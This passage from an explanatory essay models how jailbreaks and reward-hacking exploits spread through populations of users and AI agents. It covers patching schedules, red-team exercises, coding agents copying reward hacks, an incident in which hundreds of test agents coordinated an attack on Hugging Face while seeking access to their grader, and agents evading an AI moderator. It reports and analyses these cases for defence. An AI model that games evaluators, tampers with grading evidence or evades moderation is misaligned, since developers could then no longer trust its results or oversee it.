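For the special case of closed loops, Weitz and colleagues work out when the swings shrink or grow. Translated to exploits, their condition compares two ratios. The first is the exploit's advantage under a lenient policy when most others use it, divided by its advantage when few do. The second is the advantage of plain use under a strict policy when most others use the exploit, divided by the advantage of plain use when few do. The swings grow if the first ratio is larger. For instance, as the exploit spreads, sharing might raise its advantage under the lenient policy from 2 to 3 and lower the advantage of plain use under the strict policy from 2 to 1. The ratios are then 1.5 and 0.5, so the swings grow. If popularity mostly attracts detection, the second ratio could be larger, and the population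 would settle into a steady mix.

When the swings grow, the population stays near each extreme longer each time before it suddenly moves to the next. A developer could therefore have a long quiet period under a lenient policy, conclude that people had lost interest in the exploit, and then face a larger outbreak than the last one.

Reacting faster helps in some related models. In *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), where the resource varies from place to place, the cycles stop once the resource updates fast enough. But *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) cites earlier work in which a difference in speed between the two sides could itself produce lasting cycles. Couto and colleagues' lenders could also lose by adapting faster. In this model, a developer can stop the swings more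 dependably by making the exploit less rewarding as it spreads, for example by removing whole groups of accounts that use the same text.

### How fast is fast enough?

How quickly a developer must patch an exploit depends on how long it takes to cause harm with it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some threshold. The one in this paper concerns novices who would need weeks or months of help from an AI system to cause large-scale harm.

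The hypothetical developer updates its model and filters every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that its classifiers catch, people post online, or outsiders report for a reward. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them. To measure how well this works, it pays a group of people, called a red team, to try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The result is a curve showing how much time it takes to get a given number of answers.

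A simple red-team exercise would make patching look less effective than it is. A red-team member who found a powerful jailbreak could obtain every answer on the list before the daily patch. A real attacker would need time to act on each answer and could use only a few a day. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch every 24 hours or after three successful requests, whichever comes first. If the red team rarely finds jailbreaks, the developer can make several variations of each one found and give them to different members. This gives a more reliable estimate of how well patching works than waiting for more discoveries would.

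They also evaluate account bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-team members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks, and that time determines the size of the penalty.

Patching increases the time people spend evading safeguards, which corresponds to the effort *c* in the payoff formula. Suppose an attacker needs 90 answers, can use three a day and takes five days to find each new jailbreak. With daily patches, each jailbreak yields three answers, so the attacker needs 30 jailbreaks and 150 days of searching. With weekly patches, each yields 21 answers, so the attacker needs only five jailbreaks and 25 days of searching. But if other people post a working jailbreak every day, searching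 takes almost no time under either schedule. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, with access to whatever is circulating online.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure in which a single jailbreak defeats all the safeguards. With their example numbers, risk takes three months to rise above the threshold. The developer has promised to fix any such problem or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. They describe the one-month figure as arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on estimates they call highly uncertain.

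The simulation is stricter than an imitation model in assuming that everybody gets the jailbreak at once, but more lenient in assuming that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. A widely shared jailbreak might attract people who would never have tried otherwise. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that take only a few days, for which even a quick patch could come too late.

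### What Anthropic reported in 2026

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier and brought the model back on 1 July.

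Nobody could use the model during the 19 days between the suspension and the return, so no exploit could spread. Had the model stayed available, an exploit growing at the rate from the start of this section would have gone from 0.1 to 93 percent of interested users in that time. Suspending access is the only response that stops every exploit at once, known or unknown, but it also stops all permitted use. The 19 days are not an exact measure of patch time, because they include negotiations with the government and Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready.

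Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well it handles variations. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic considers the original bypass minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so outsiders can check.

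Anthropic generally leaves a "safety margin" by deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only the harmless part of what it blocks. This gives the developer time, because the first exploits to spread obtain little of value, but it also means false refusals for honest users. At launch, Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, with a weaker model answering instead. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had reduced such switches for biology questions by about 85 percent in the company's tests. So within two months of its return, Fable 5 had become stricter about code and more lenient about biology. These changes confirm that a policy's strictness can move in both directions after release, though two changes in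 different fields aren't the kind of cycle that Weitz and colleagues describe.

Account bans are harder to assess. Anthropic mentions access controls and retrospective analysis of misuse among its safeguards, but the two most detailed posts on the Fable 5 safeguards contain no figures on how many accounts it closed or how quickly.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with its partners to decide which ones need the fastest response. The scale considers how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. Staff can raise the rating if a jailbreak will take a long time to patch. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

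The last two criteria should help predict how fast an exploit will spread, but the scale doesn't include its actual growth rate, which a developer could add from usage logs. Suppose two exploits are equally harmful. The first is used by 2 percent of users and has a growth rate of 0.1 a day, while the second is used by 0.1 percent and has a growth rate of 0.5 a day. The first has 20 times as many users today, but in two weeks it will have reached 8 percent and the second 52 percent, so the developer should patch the second one first.

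## What changes when the users are AI agents?

AI agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. They also face fixed rules, such as the automatic tests that grade their work, and they can find exploits and pass them on. Imitation models assume a large population of similar individuals who see each other's results, and agents fit this assumption better than people do. Thousands of agents may be copies of one model, and each can read another's work as soon as it appears and reuse it with almost no effort. Researchers can also keep everything each agent read and wrote, whereas people mostly copy exploits in private.

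### Coding agents that see a colleague's exploit

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write programs for an automatic evaluator to test. The evaluator had known flaws, so a program could pass without solving its problem. AI researchers call exploiting such flaws reward hacking. In the terms of population models, the evaluator is the policy, a pass for a wrong program is what it should withhold, and a way of gaming the evaluator is an exploit. The evaluator never changed, so this is the case of a fixed policy.

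To make two agents that used exploits, the researchers trained small, freely downloadable models on invented documents that mentioned the flaws, then rewarded them for passing the evaluator. Each agent came to rely mainly on one type of exploit. Fourteen other models then received a new problem, with three, five or ten of these agents' passing programs for reference. The programs were written for different problems, so their answers didn't help, but the exploit still worked. A stricter evaluator checked which of the fourteen models' programs really solved their problems.

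The table shows how often some of the models used an exploit after seeing the type that spread more easily, as a percentage of the programs they wrote.

| Model | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 73.6 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 25.2 | 40.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
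| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With ten examples of the other type, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit only 18.6 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues think the first type spread better because it looked like a normal part of a software project. In a separate test, two Gemini models given five honest programs never used an exploit. Studies of human forums lack this comparison.

GPT-5.5's low exploit rate rose once it got feedback. When its first program failed, it received the evaluator's error report and could try again for up to eight rounds. With ten examples, it then used an exploit on 25 percent of the problems it had failed at first. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.4 percent, because it excludes the problems GPT-5.5 passed on its first attempt and allows several attempts at the others. But failure alone probably doesn't explain the rise. In a related test where agents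 got feedback and an honest plan, no model used exploits on more than about 1 percent of problems, though GPT-5.5 didn't take part. So a developer who tests only an agent's first attempt can badly underestimate how readily it copies.

Copies of one model differ far less than people do in their willingness to use an exploit, so if one copy is willing, most of the others probably are too. Replacing the model can also change that willingness suddenly. If a company replaced all its Claude Opus 4.7 agents with Claude Opus 5, adoption under the conditions of this experiment would fall from 85 to 17 percent without any change to the evaluator.

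### When does an exploit grow along a chain?

Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each agent received passing programs from the agent before it, so only the first agent saw the original source's work. On the full set of problems, exploits generally became less common from one agent to the next as honest programs diluted them. On problems that the model usually failed, exploits persisted in several chains, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents they became more common.

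A short calculation explains the difference. Let *x* be the share of exploits among one agent's passing programs, and suppose the next agent sees *k* of these programs. If *x* is small, the chance that one of them contains an exploit is about *kx*. Let θ be the chance that an agent who has seen one exploit produces another, and *u* the chance that an agent who has seen none writes a passing program. The next agent's share of exploits is then about *kx*θ/*u*, so each step multiplies the share by

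*R* = *k*θ/*u*.

A rare exploit spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose an agent sees five programs and has a 10 percent chance of copying a single exploit. *R* is about 0.6 on easy problems, where *u* might be 0.8, and about 1.7 on hard problems, where *u* might be 0.3. The chance of copying is the same in both cases, but on easy problems the agent also passes along many honest programs.

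The formula assumes that agents never invent the exploit themselves and that their chance of copying it stays the same along the chain. It also applies only when the exploit is rare. Even with *R* below 1, an exploit can still grow once it is common enough.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the estimated *R* was 3.4 (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when comments justified the exploit, and below 1 when they didn't. As programs passed along the chain, justifications became more common and more persuasive, and agents began to embed the exploit in otherwise normal code. The sixth agent's work was far more contagious than the original. With ten examples, Qwen3-235B's adoption rose from 16 percent to 87 percent. The replicator equation doesn't capture this change in the exploit because it treats strategies as fixed.

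Hu and colleagues then tested the threshold directly by mixing honest programs into what each agent passed on. The formula predicted that the exploit would stop growing once these made up about 53 percent of the candidate programs. The exploit grew with no added programs, persisted at 36 percent, and declined at 53 and 69 percent. Each condition had only three chains, but this is still unusually strong evidence for a population model, because changing one factor turned growth into decline roughly where the formula predicted.

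### What code review achieves and what it costs

A reviewer who checks programs before they reach the next agent changes *R* to

*R* × (share of exploits accepted)/(share of other passing programs accepted).

With *R* at 3.4, a reviewer who accepts 90 percent of the other programs has to accept fewer than 26 percent of the exploits to stop a rare exploit from growing. If *R* were 6.3, the limit would be 14 percent. Strictness alone doesn't help, because a reviewer who rejected half of all programs at random would leave *R* unchanged.

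In the experiments, AI reviewers blocked most exploits, and some blocked nearly all. But even the reviewers that caught the most exploits rejected some correct programs, which is the equivalent of a false refusal. Most reviewers accepted more exploits when they learned that a program had passed the automatic tests, so the flawed evaluator made bad programs look trustworthy. When agents reviewed their own work, they used fewer exploits, but most models still used some. Hu and colleagues recommend checking final programs with an evaluator that doesn't have the same flaws. They tested review only where one agent planned and another wrote the code, and all their tasks were Python problems with three known types of exploit. Review may work better or worse in other settings.

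An exploit can also spread without anyone copying it. In another experiment, an AI coordinator assigned each problem to one of four agents after seeing their past programs and test results. Several coordinators chose the exploiting agent more often than they chose an honest version of the same model. The exploit's share of the work grew because its results looked good. A chatbot exploit can spread in a similar way when satisfied users bring in newcomers.

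### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the coding experiments, the researchers decided which agents saw which programs. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability created their own channel, an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents found the board and sent more than 70,000 messages. Of these, 684 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) analyses the incident using accounts by OpenAI and by independent reviewers at METR and Redwood Research.

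The agents on the board already had a way to produce correct answers without doing their tasks as intended. But according to the published description of the test, a grader would check how they had obtained their answers. Most of those who joined in the busiest hour were looking for information about the grader or access to it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make this check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores. They had responded to the published policy, which differed from the one OpenAI was using.

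Graber models the decision to attack as a *mean field game*, in which there are so many players that each one responds to the population as a whole and has a negligible effect on it. Players plan ahead instead of copying others. In equilibrium, each player's plan is the best available given how the population will behave, and these plans together produce that behaviour.

Let *z* be the probability, in an agent's view, that the grader checks how it got its answer. If there is a check, the answer is worthless unless the attack changes the evidence. Let *r* be the rate at which an agent expects to manage this for itself, and *C* the most that the collective benefit of the attack can add. If there is no check, the answer already counts, and attacking only brings a risk of being caught, at a rate *h*. Attacking can therefore pay only if *z*(*r* + *C*) is greater than (1 − *z*)*h*, which means

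*z* > *h*/(*h* + *r* + *C*).

If no agent's belief exceeds this threshold, none of them attacks, whatever the others do. With invented values of *h* = 1, *r* = 2 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 25 percent.

The threshold implies that the more firmly agents believe in a check, the more reason they have to tamper with the evidence. Announcing that nobody checks would remove that reason, but it would also make the test useless. A greater risk of detection helps, but the risk has to be very high when agents strongly believe in the check. With *r* + *C* = 3, *h* has to be at least 3 if agents are 50 percent sure of the check, and at least 27 if they are 90 percent sure.

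Graber favours making the evidence impossible to change. Both *r* and *C* are then zero, and no agent attacks as long as it sees some risk and isn't completely certain of the check. Graber admits that this result is nearly true by definition, since changing the evidence is the only reason to attack in the model. The result still shows which security measure matters most if the model is right.

### Contagion or a common cause?

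For 32 hours on 9 and 10 July, about 22 percent of the agents present on the board were attacking. The share then rose to about 92 percent in roughly 13 hours. Imitation would produce a similar S-shaped rise, so anyone who saw only the curve might conclude that the agents were copying each other.

But agents that start attacking at the same time may be responding to the same change rather than copying each other. In the Hugging Face incident, agents posted six discoveries that made attacking more effective, and each one lowered the belief threshold at which an attack was worthwhile. In one version of Graber's model, agents hold different beliefs about the grader and don't affect each other, and each discovery doubles *r*. With Graber's fitted values, and ignoring any benefit from waiting for later discoveries, the thresholds are:

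| Discoveries so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief above which attacking pays | 91% | 83% | 71% | 56% | 38% | 24% | 14% |

An agent that is 60 percent sure of the check joins after the third discovery, whether ten others are attacking or five hundred.

This version reproduced five of the six features of the incident that Graber had chosen to test, including the long plateau and the time of the surge. Its error for the cumulative number of attackers was about half that of a simple S-curve. The comparison favors this version, though, because Graber gave it, but not the S-curve, the times of the six discoveries. Graber didn't fit an imitation model with the same information, so the result shows that contagion isn't needed to explain the surge but doesn't rule it out.

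The hourly figures are also consistent with both explanations. In the first four hours after a discovery early on 11 July, there were 8, 38, 74 and then 100 new attackers. Smaller bursts of 64 and 20 came around later discoveries. This timing suggests a common cause, but the rise over the first four hours could also come from copying, or from agents reading the board at different times. Two earlier discoveries had no visible effect on the share of agents attacking.

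The board spread information from one agent to another, even if contagion in the stricter sense, where agents join because others have joined, played no part. Among agents that arrived after the fifth discovery, 87 percent attacked, and half of those did so within about 20 minutes of first reading the board. They could see both the posts and the example of hundreds of attackers, so their speed doesn't show which of the two led them to attack.

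In Ma and colleagues' infection model of jailbreaks, by contrast, agents don't weigh payoffs. At the infection and recovery probabilities used earlier, the infected share initially grows by about 20 percent a round. If agents had half as many conversations, new infections would no longer outnumber recoveries and the jailbreak would slowly die out. The coding chains are somewhere between this model and Graber's. Agents pick up the exploit from each other's work, but none recover, and the exploit declines only when honest programs displace it.

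A developer needs to know which explanation is right because each requires a different response. Reducing the number of conversations would stop the infection but do little about agents that all respond to the same post. Adding honest examples would dilute an exploit in a coding chain but wouldn't change what an agent believes about a grader. In the incident as Graber models it, removing the posts quickly or protecting the evidence would have helped most.

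### A few discoverers and many followers

Graber also tried, without success, to make the model generate the discoveries. In these versions, only attacking agents search for new methods, so discoveries become more frequent as more agents attack. In one version, the discovery typically came 11 hours after the surge it was supposed to cause. No agent searches until the attack has begun, and an agent that expects others to publish a discovery soon does better to wait.

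According to Graber, about a dozen agents made the breakthroughs and directed others, around a hundred reproduced them and packaged them for the board, and roughly 700 used the results. One coordinator sent an estimated 10 percent of all the assignments on the board. A mean field game treats agents as interchangeable, which may be reasonable for the 700 but not for the dozen. Human forums had a similar imbalance in 2023, when 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for months. A developer who estimates how soon the next exploit will appear from the number of people using the current one could therefore be far off, and may do better to watch the few who invent exploits.

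Even with the discoveries supplied, no version of the model matched the whole record. The simplest version, where all agents share one belief, didn't produce the plateau in any of the about 3,450 settings that gave a solution. It also had 309 agents joining in the busiest hour, compared with 100 in reality. Letting beliefs vary among agents fixed both problems, but then only about 83 percent of the agents present were attacking at the end, compared with 92 percent in reality. The model also doesn't allow agents to stop attacking, though 28 of the 684 did.

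The biggest weakness is that nobody measured the agents' beliefs. Graber chose a distribution of beliefs that made the curve fit, and it implies that about a fifth of the agents were nearly certain of the check. Researchers with access to the agents' transcripts could test that implication. Until they do, the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a flexible enough distribution can reproduce many curves.

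### When people copy each other's choice of agent

People who use agents can also imitate each other by choosing the same model and giving it similar instructions. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulates this with 512 users. Each user chooses one of three models and tells it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. The models wrote their strategies in advance as short programs, which play games where individual and group interests conflict.

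| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with selfish instructions | 44–82% | 81–91% |
| Welfare, from worst possible (0%) to best possible (100%) | 57–91% | 4–23% |

The ranges cover three games. Some small groups happen to consist entirely of cooperative agents, and other agents copy them because their payoffs are high. But group size also changes how much a player gains by being selfish, at least in the game where players contribute to a shared fund. The fund doubles every contribution and divides it equally among the group. In a group of four, a player who contributes 1 gets half of it back, so keeping it gains 0.5. In a group of 64, the player gets back only about 0.03, so keeping it gains 0.97. The simulation therefore can't show how much of the difference between group sizes comes from the way agents copy each other and how much comes from the game's payoffs.

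The users also copy loosely. They follow the Fermi rule with a selection strength of 1, and scaled payoffs range from 0 to 1, so even a user with the lowest possible payoff who meets one with the highest switches only 73 percent of the time. Selfish instructions still took over in large groups, which suggests that a modest preference for better results is enough for them to spread. The paper reports that the results depend on selection strength, but larger groups carried a greater risk of bad outcomes throughout.

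Developers face the same risk here as they do from a laxer competitor. Even if nobody ever jailbreaks an assistant that refuses to take advantage of others, its users may leave for one that will. The simulation leaves out price, habit and brand, which also influence real users, so it can't predict how fast they would switch.

### What agent evidence implies for human users

How often people copy exploits is still unknown, and the experiments with agents can't be used to estimate it. Under the same conditions, adoption ranged from under 1 percent to 85 percent depending on the model, and there is no reason to think people resemble any one of these models more than the others. The researchers also chose what the agents read, showing them the exploits along with the information that these programs had passed. People have to look for exploits, decide whom to believe, and risk an account they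 may need for other things.

Conclusions about agents are more likely to apply to people when they depend less on who does the copying. If people mostly share what worked, successful plain requests should dilute exploits on a forum, just as honest programs do in a chain of agents. Exploits should then spread fastest for requests that usually fail when made plainly, which a developer could check by comparing topics. An exploit may also spread better once somebody explains why using it is justified. This seems plausible for people too, but the evidence so far comes only from agents.

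The incident also shows how much data it takes to recognize contagion. The public records give the times when each of 1,206 agents started, first read the board, first wrote on it and joined the attack. No study of human jailbreakers has comparable data. Yet Graber couldn't test whether agents that got assignments from a coordinator joined sooner than similar agents that didn't, because the records don't show who assigned work to whom. A developer whose usage logs contain only times and counts couldn't test this either.

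With agents, researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by posting the same discovery to several isolated groups and showing each group a different number of agents already using it. If adoption rose with that number, the agents would be responding to each other as well as to the discovery. A website that collects prompts could run a similar test on people by hiding the vote counts from some visitors.

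## Where do these population models fail?

The replicator equation can only change the shares of strategies that somebody already uses. Each strategy's growth is its share multiplied by its advantage, so a share of zero stays at zero. A developer who establishes that plain use beats all 50 exploits on a list therefore learns nothing about exploits that aren't on it.

### Adding discovery to the model

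Biologists deal with this problem by adding mutation. Suppose a fraction μ of plain users discover an exploit in each time unit, but it pays δ less than plain use. Its share then changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = μ(1 − *x*) − δ*x*(1 − *x*),

and settles at μ/δ as long as μ is smaller than δ. If 0.02 percent of plain users discover the exploit in each time unit and δ is 2, then 0.01 percent of interested users are using it at any moment. People keep finding it and giving it up.

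A new exploit can displace plain use if it benefits users more, so how long a policy lasts depends on how soon somebody finds one. Suppose users try 200 new ideas a month, one idea in 1,000 beats plain use, and 18 percent of those catch on (the chance calculated earlier for a single user among 1,000, with β at 0.1). A successful exploit then appears about once every 28 months, and the policy has a 65 percent chance of surviving its first year. If users try ten times as many ideas, the average wait falls to under three months. These rates are invented, and a developer can hardly estimate how many untried ideas would work.

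Simulations can include the search for new strategies. In *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, Cai, Ishimizu and colleagues (2025) had two AI agents try to exchange forbidden information while a third moderated and stopped the conversation if it noticed a violation. Each participant kept up to 20 written strategies. It favoured those that had worked, sometimes combined two of them, and often wrote a new one after reviewing its recent failures.

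Over 50 rounds, the agents generally talked for longer and conveyed more of the information, though progress was uneven. In a simulated illegal pet trade, agents running on GPT-4o completed 136 exchanges out of an apparent maximum of 250. The moderator's rules stayed the same throughout, so the agents' search was enough to make the rules less effective.

In another version, the agents replaced their whole set of strategies each time. They did slightly better at first but fell clearly behind after about 35 rounds. Agents in both versions invented strategies, so this comparison shows the benefit of building on what has worked, not the benefit of invention itself. The agents also talked only in pairs, so the simulation can't show how fast an invention would spread through a population.

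Statisticians instead estimate how much a test has missed. To estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, the classic Good-Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 test sessions turn up 30 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the next session has about a 3 percent chance of showing a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of coding agents' work, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance was below 10 percent.

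The method requires the developer to test on the same mix of tasks that users will bring, or to know exactly how the two mixes differ. This requirement may be realistic for accidents during ordinary work, but people who search for exploits change what they try whenever something fails. Li and colleagues explain that if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily between observations, the problem would be "hopeless", because past tests would contain no information about the future. So the method can help a developer decide when it has tested enough for ordinary mistakes, but it can't rule out new exploits.

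### Worse strategies don't always disappear

A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy always gives a higher payoff, whatever others do. Under the replicator equation, a dominated strategy dies out because its share keeps shrinking relative to the better strategy's. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010) proved in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics* that dominated strategies can survive under many other learning rules.

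Their theorem covers every rule that meets four conditions:

- Small changes in payoffs or shares never cause sudden jumps in behaviour.
- Strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow.
- The population never comes to rest while somebody could gain by switching.
- If the best strategy is one that nobody uses, some people start using it.

For any such rule, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points.

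A version of rock-paper-scissors shows how this happens. A loss scores −2 and a win scores only 1, which keeps the share of players using each strategy cycling. A fourth strategy copies scissors but always scores slightly less. Now and then, players pick one of the four strategies at random and may switch to it if it scores higher than their current one. The copy keeps losing players to scissors, but whenever scissors does well, some players who are losing with rock or paper switch to the copy. The copy's share repeatedly reached at least 10 percent of players, even when it scored 0.31 less than scissors.

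A website that lists old and new exploits side by side could have a similar effect, since visitors choose from a list instead of copying a person. Some users might still choose an outdated exploit even though a newer version is better in every way. This can happen only while payoffs keep changing, for instance because users and policy go through the cycles described earlier. Once payoffs settle, rules that meet the four conditions eliminate dominated strategies too.

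The theorem doesn't apply to the replicator equation, because people who only copy can't start using a strategy that nobody uses. It doesn't apply to Schlag's proportional rule either, since that rule leads to the replicator equation. The Fermi rule also eliminates dominated strategies if people compare average payoffs, because a strategy with a higher payoff then always grows faster in proportion to its share. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, identified a wider class of rules that eliminate dominated strategies, including some based on imitation. People who always switch to the best strategy never choose a dominated one, and the theorem doesn't apply to them because a tiny change in payoffs can make them all switch to a different strategy.

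But a small departure from pure copying can reverse the result. When Hofbauer and Sandholm combined 90 percent copying with 10 percent direct choice from the list, the dominated strategy survived.

Even pure copying can preserve a worse strategy, depending on how people choose whom to copy. In *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) model people who prefer to learn about a different strategy. Each person meets someone at random and, if they both use the same strategy, tries once more. If they find a different strategy, they adopt it with a probability proportional to its payoff, without comparing it with their own. People who use a common strategy often meet someone else using it first, so they make more second attempts, which helps the rare strategy.

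With constant payoffs, their equation for this case simplifies to

share of the worse strategy = (2ρ − 1)/(1 + ρ),

where ρ is its payoff divided by that of the better one. If plain use pays 5 and an exploit pays 4, ρ is 0.8 and the exploit settles at a third of users. It can grow to that level from a tiny start, even though the invasion test from earlier says that plain use should resist it. If it pays less than half as much as plain use, it dies out.

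Other habits favour whatever is already common. If people consider only the strategy that most of their contacts use, an exploit that is already in the majority can stay there even after a patch makes it slightly worse than plain use.

The best defence of the simpler models is that most people probably compare a new method with what they already have. If they switch only to something better, an exploit that is worse than plain use can't survive under a fixed policy. It might still survive if the policy keeps changing. Mertikopoulos and Viossat simulated people facing an environment that alternates between two states, with one strategy that always paid 0.05 less than another. Although people compared payoffs, the worse strategy averaged about 20 percent of the population, and about 10 percent when it paid 0.1 less. These disadvantages are fairly small, since the best payoffs in the game were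 1. A developer should therefore make plain use clearly better than known exploits.

### When users want different things

An average payoff can predict the wrong outcome if users differ in what they want. Suppose 20 percent of interested users are keen and value what the exploit obtains at 10, while the other 80 percent are casual and value it at 2. As in the earlier example, the exploit works half the time, effort and expected sanctions each reduce its payoff by 1, and plain use has a payoff of 1. The exploit's payoff is then 5 − 2 = 3 for keen users, 2 more than plain use, and 1 − 2 = −1 for casual users, 2 less than plain use.

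The exploit's average advantage is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.2, so a model with one average payoff predicts that the exploit will die out. But if people learn from others who want similar things, the exploit will take over among the keen users. In the table, 1 percent of each group uses the exploit at the start.

| Time units | Share predicted from the average payoff | Actual share with two groups |
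|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 16% |
| 5 | almost 0% | 20% |

The share even falls at first, because casual users give up faster than keen users join. A developer who saw only this decline might conclude that the policy was working.

The overall share doesn't determine what happens next, either. If 10 percent of users have the exploit, the share will rise if they are all keen and fall if they are all casual. Zusai (2018), in *Distributional stability and deterministic equilibrium selection under heterogeneous evolutionary dynamics*, explains that this happens under the replicator equation and most other common rules, because people switch more readily when they have more to gain. The standard exception is when everyone reconsiders at the same rate and switches to whatever is best for them. In the example, the share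 would then move from 10 towards 20 percent at the same speed whoever was using the exploit.

Differences in what users want can also look like frequency dependence. The share in the table levels off at 20 percent although nobody's payoff depends on it, and the growth of the overall log odds slows down as it would if wider use made detection more likely. The effect of a penalty depends on which explanation is correct. If the exploit's advantage were 2 − 10*x* for everyone, where *x* is the share using it, an extra expected penalty of 1 would cut the share from 20 to 10 percent. With the two groups, the share would still settle at 20 percent because keen users would still gain 1. A penalty above 2 would end the exploit's use in both cases.

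The models can account for differences between users by giving each group its own equation, as Saig and Rosenfeld do. Zusai finds that if people choose between two options and switch only to the better one, having more to gain can make them switch faster without changing which resting points are stable. But the initial mix of users can determine which of those points the population reaches. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) notes that a population may also reach different stable outcomes from the same starting point, depending on its learning rule.

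Developers rarely know what users want, but account histories provide some evidence. If the same accounts use an exploit month after month while others never use it, a likely explanation is that the two groups want different things. If people keep switching in both directions, the two strategies may have similar payoffs.

### A policy can be stable and still unsafe

For some harms, the right measure is the number of people who use the exploit, not their share. In the discovery example, plain use had an advantage of 2 and the exploit could never spread, but 0.01 percent of people still used it. If a million people want what the policy withholds, that is 100 people. If each has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 39 percent. Doubling the advantage of plain use would halve the number of people to 50, but the chance would still be 22 percent.

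The share also doesn't measure turnover. With a million interested users, about 200 people discover the exploit in each time unit, and most soon give it up. Over ten time units, up to 2,000 different people will have used it, although never many more than 100 use it at once.

A better measure for comparing exploits is

expected harm = *N* · *x* · *h* · *D*,

where *N* is the number of interested users, *x* the exploit's share, *h* the chance that someone who uses it goes on to cause the harm, and *D* the severity of that harm. Suppose one exploit has a share of 40 percent, causes harm half the time and has a severity of 1. With a million users, the expected harm is 200,000. Another has a share of only 0.01 percent and leads to harm one time in 1,000, but with a severity of 10 million. Its expected harm is a million, five times as much.

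Clymer and colleagues use a more detailed formula for large-scale harm. They multiply the expected number of attempts per year by the damage from a success and by the average chance of success, which depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards lower that chance by using up some of that time. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI system to find how much risk the system adds.

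Suppose 100 people make an attempt each year. Eighty give up after a month and 20 persist for six months. Without safeguards, the chances of success are 0.1 percent after one month and 2 percent after six, which gives an expected 0.48 successes a year. Now suppose safeguards take up half of everyone's time, so that people get only as much done in six months as they did in three before. If the chances fall to 0.02 and 0.5 percent, the expected number of successes falls to 0.116 a year. The 20 persistent people account for 0.1 of these, or 86 percent. A developer who reduced the exploit's share by discouraging only the other 80 would barely reduce the risk.

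Tests before release also tend to miss rare failures. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent. A test of 1,000 such requests would find no harmful answers 99 times in 100. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the chance of a harmful answer for each test request, even when the model normally refused. They then used the ten highest chances to forecast the highest chance in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

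The forecast is based on the assumptions that the larger set of requests will contain the same kinds of request as the test, and that attackers won't adapt. If people share what works, the most dangerous requests will be much more common than in a random sample, and the real risk could be well above the forecast.

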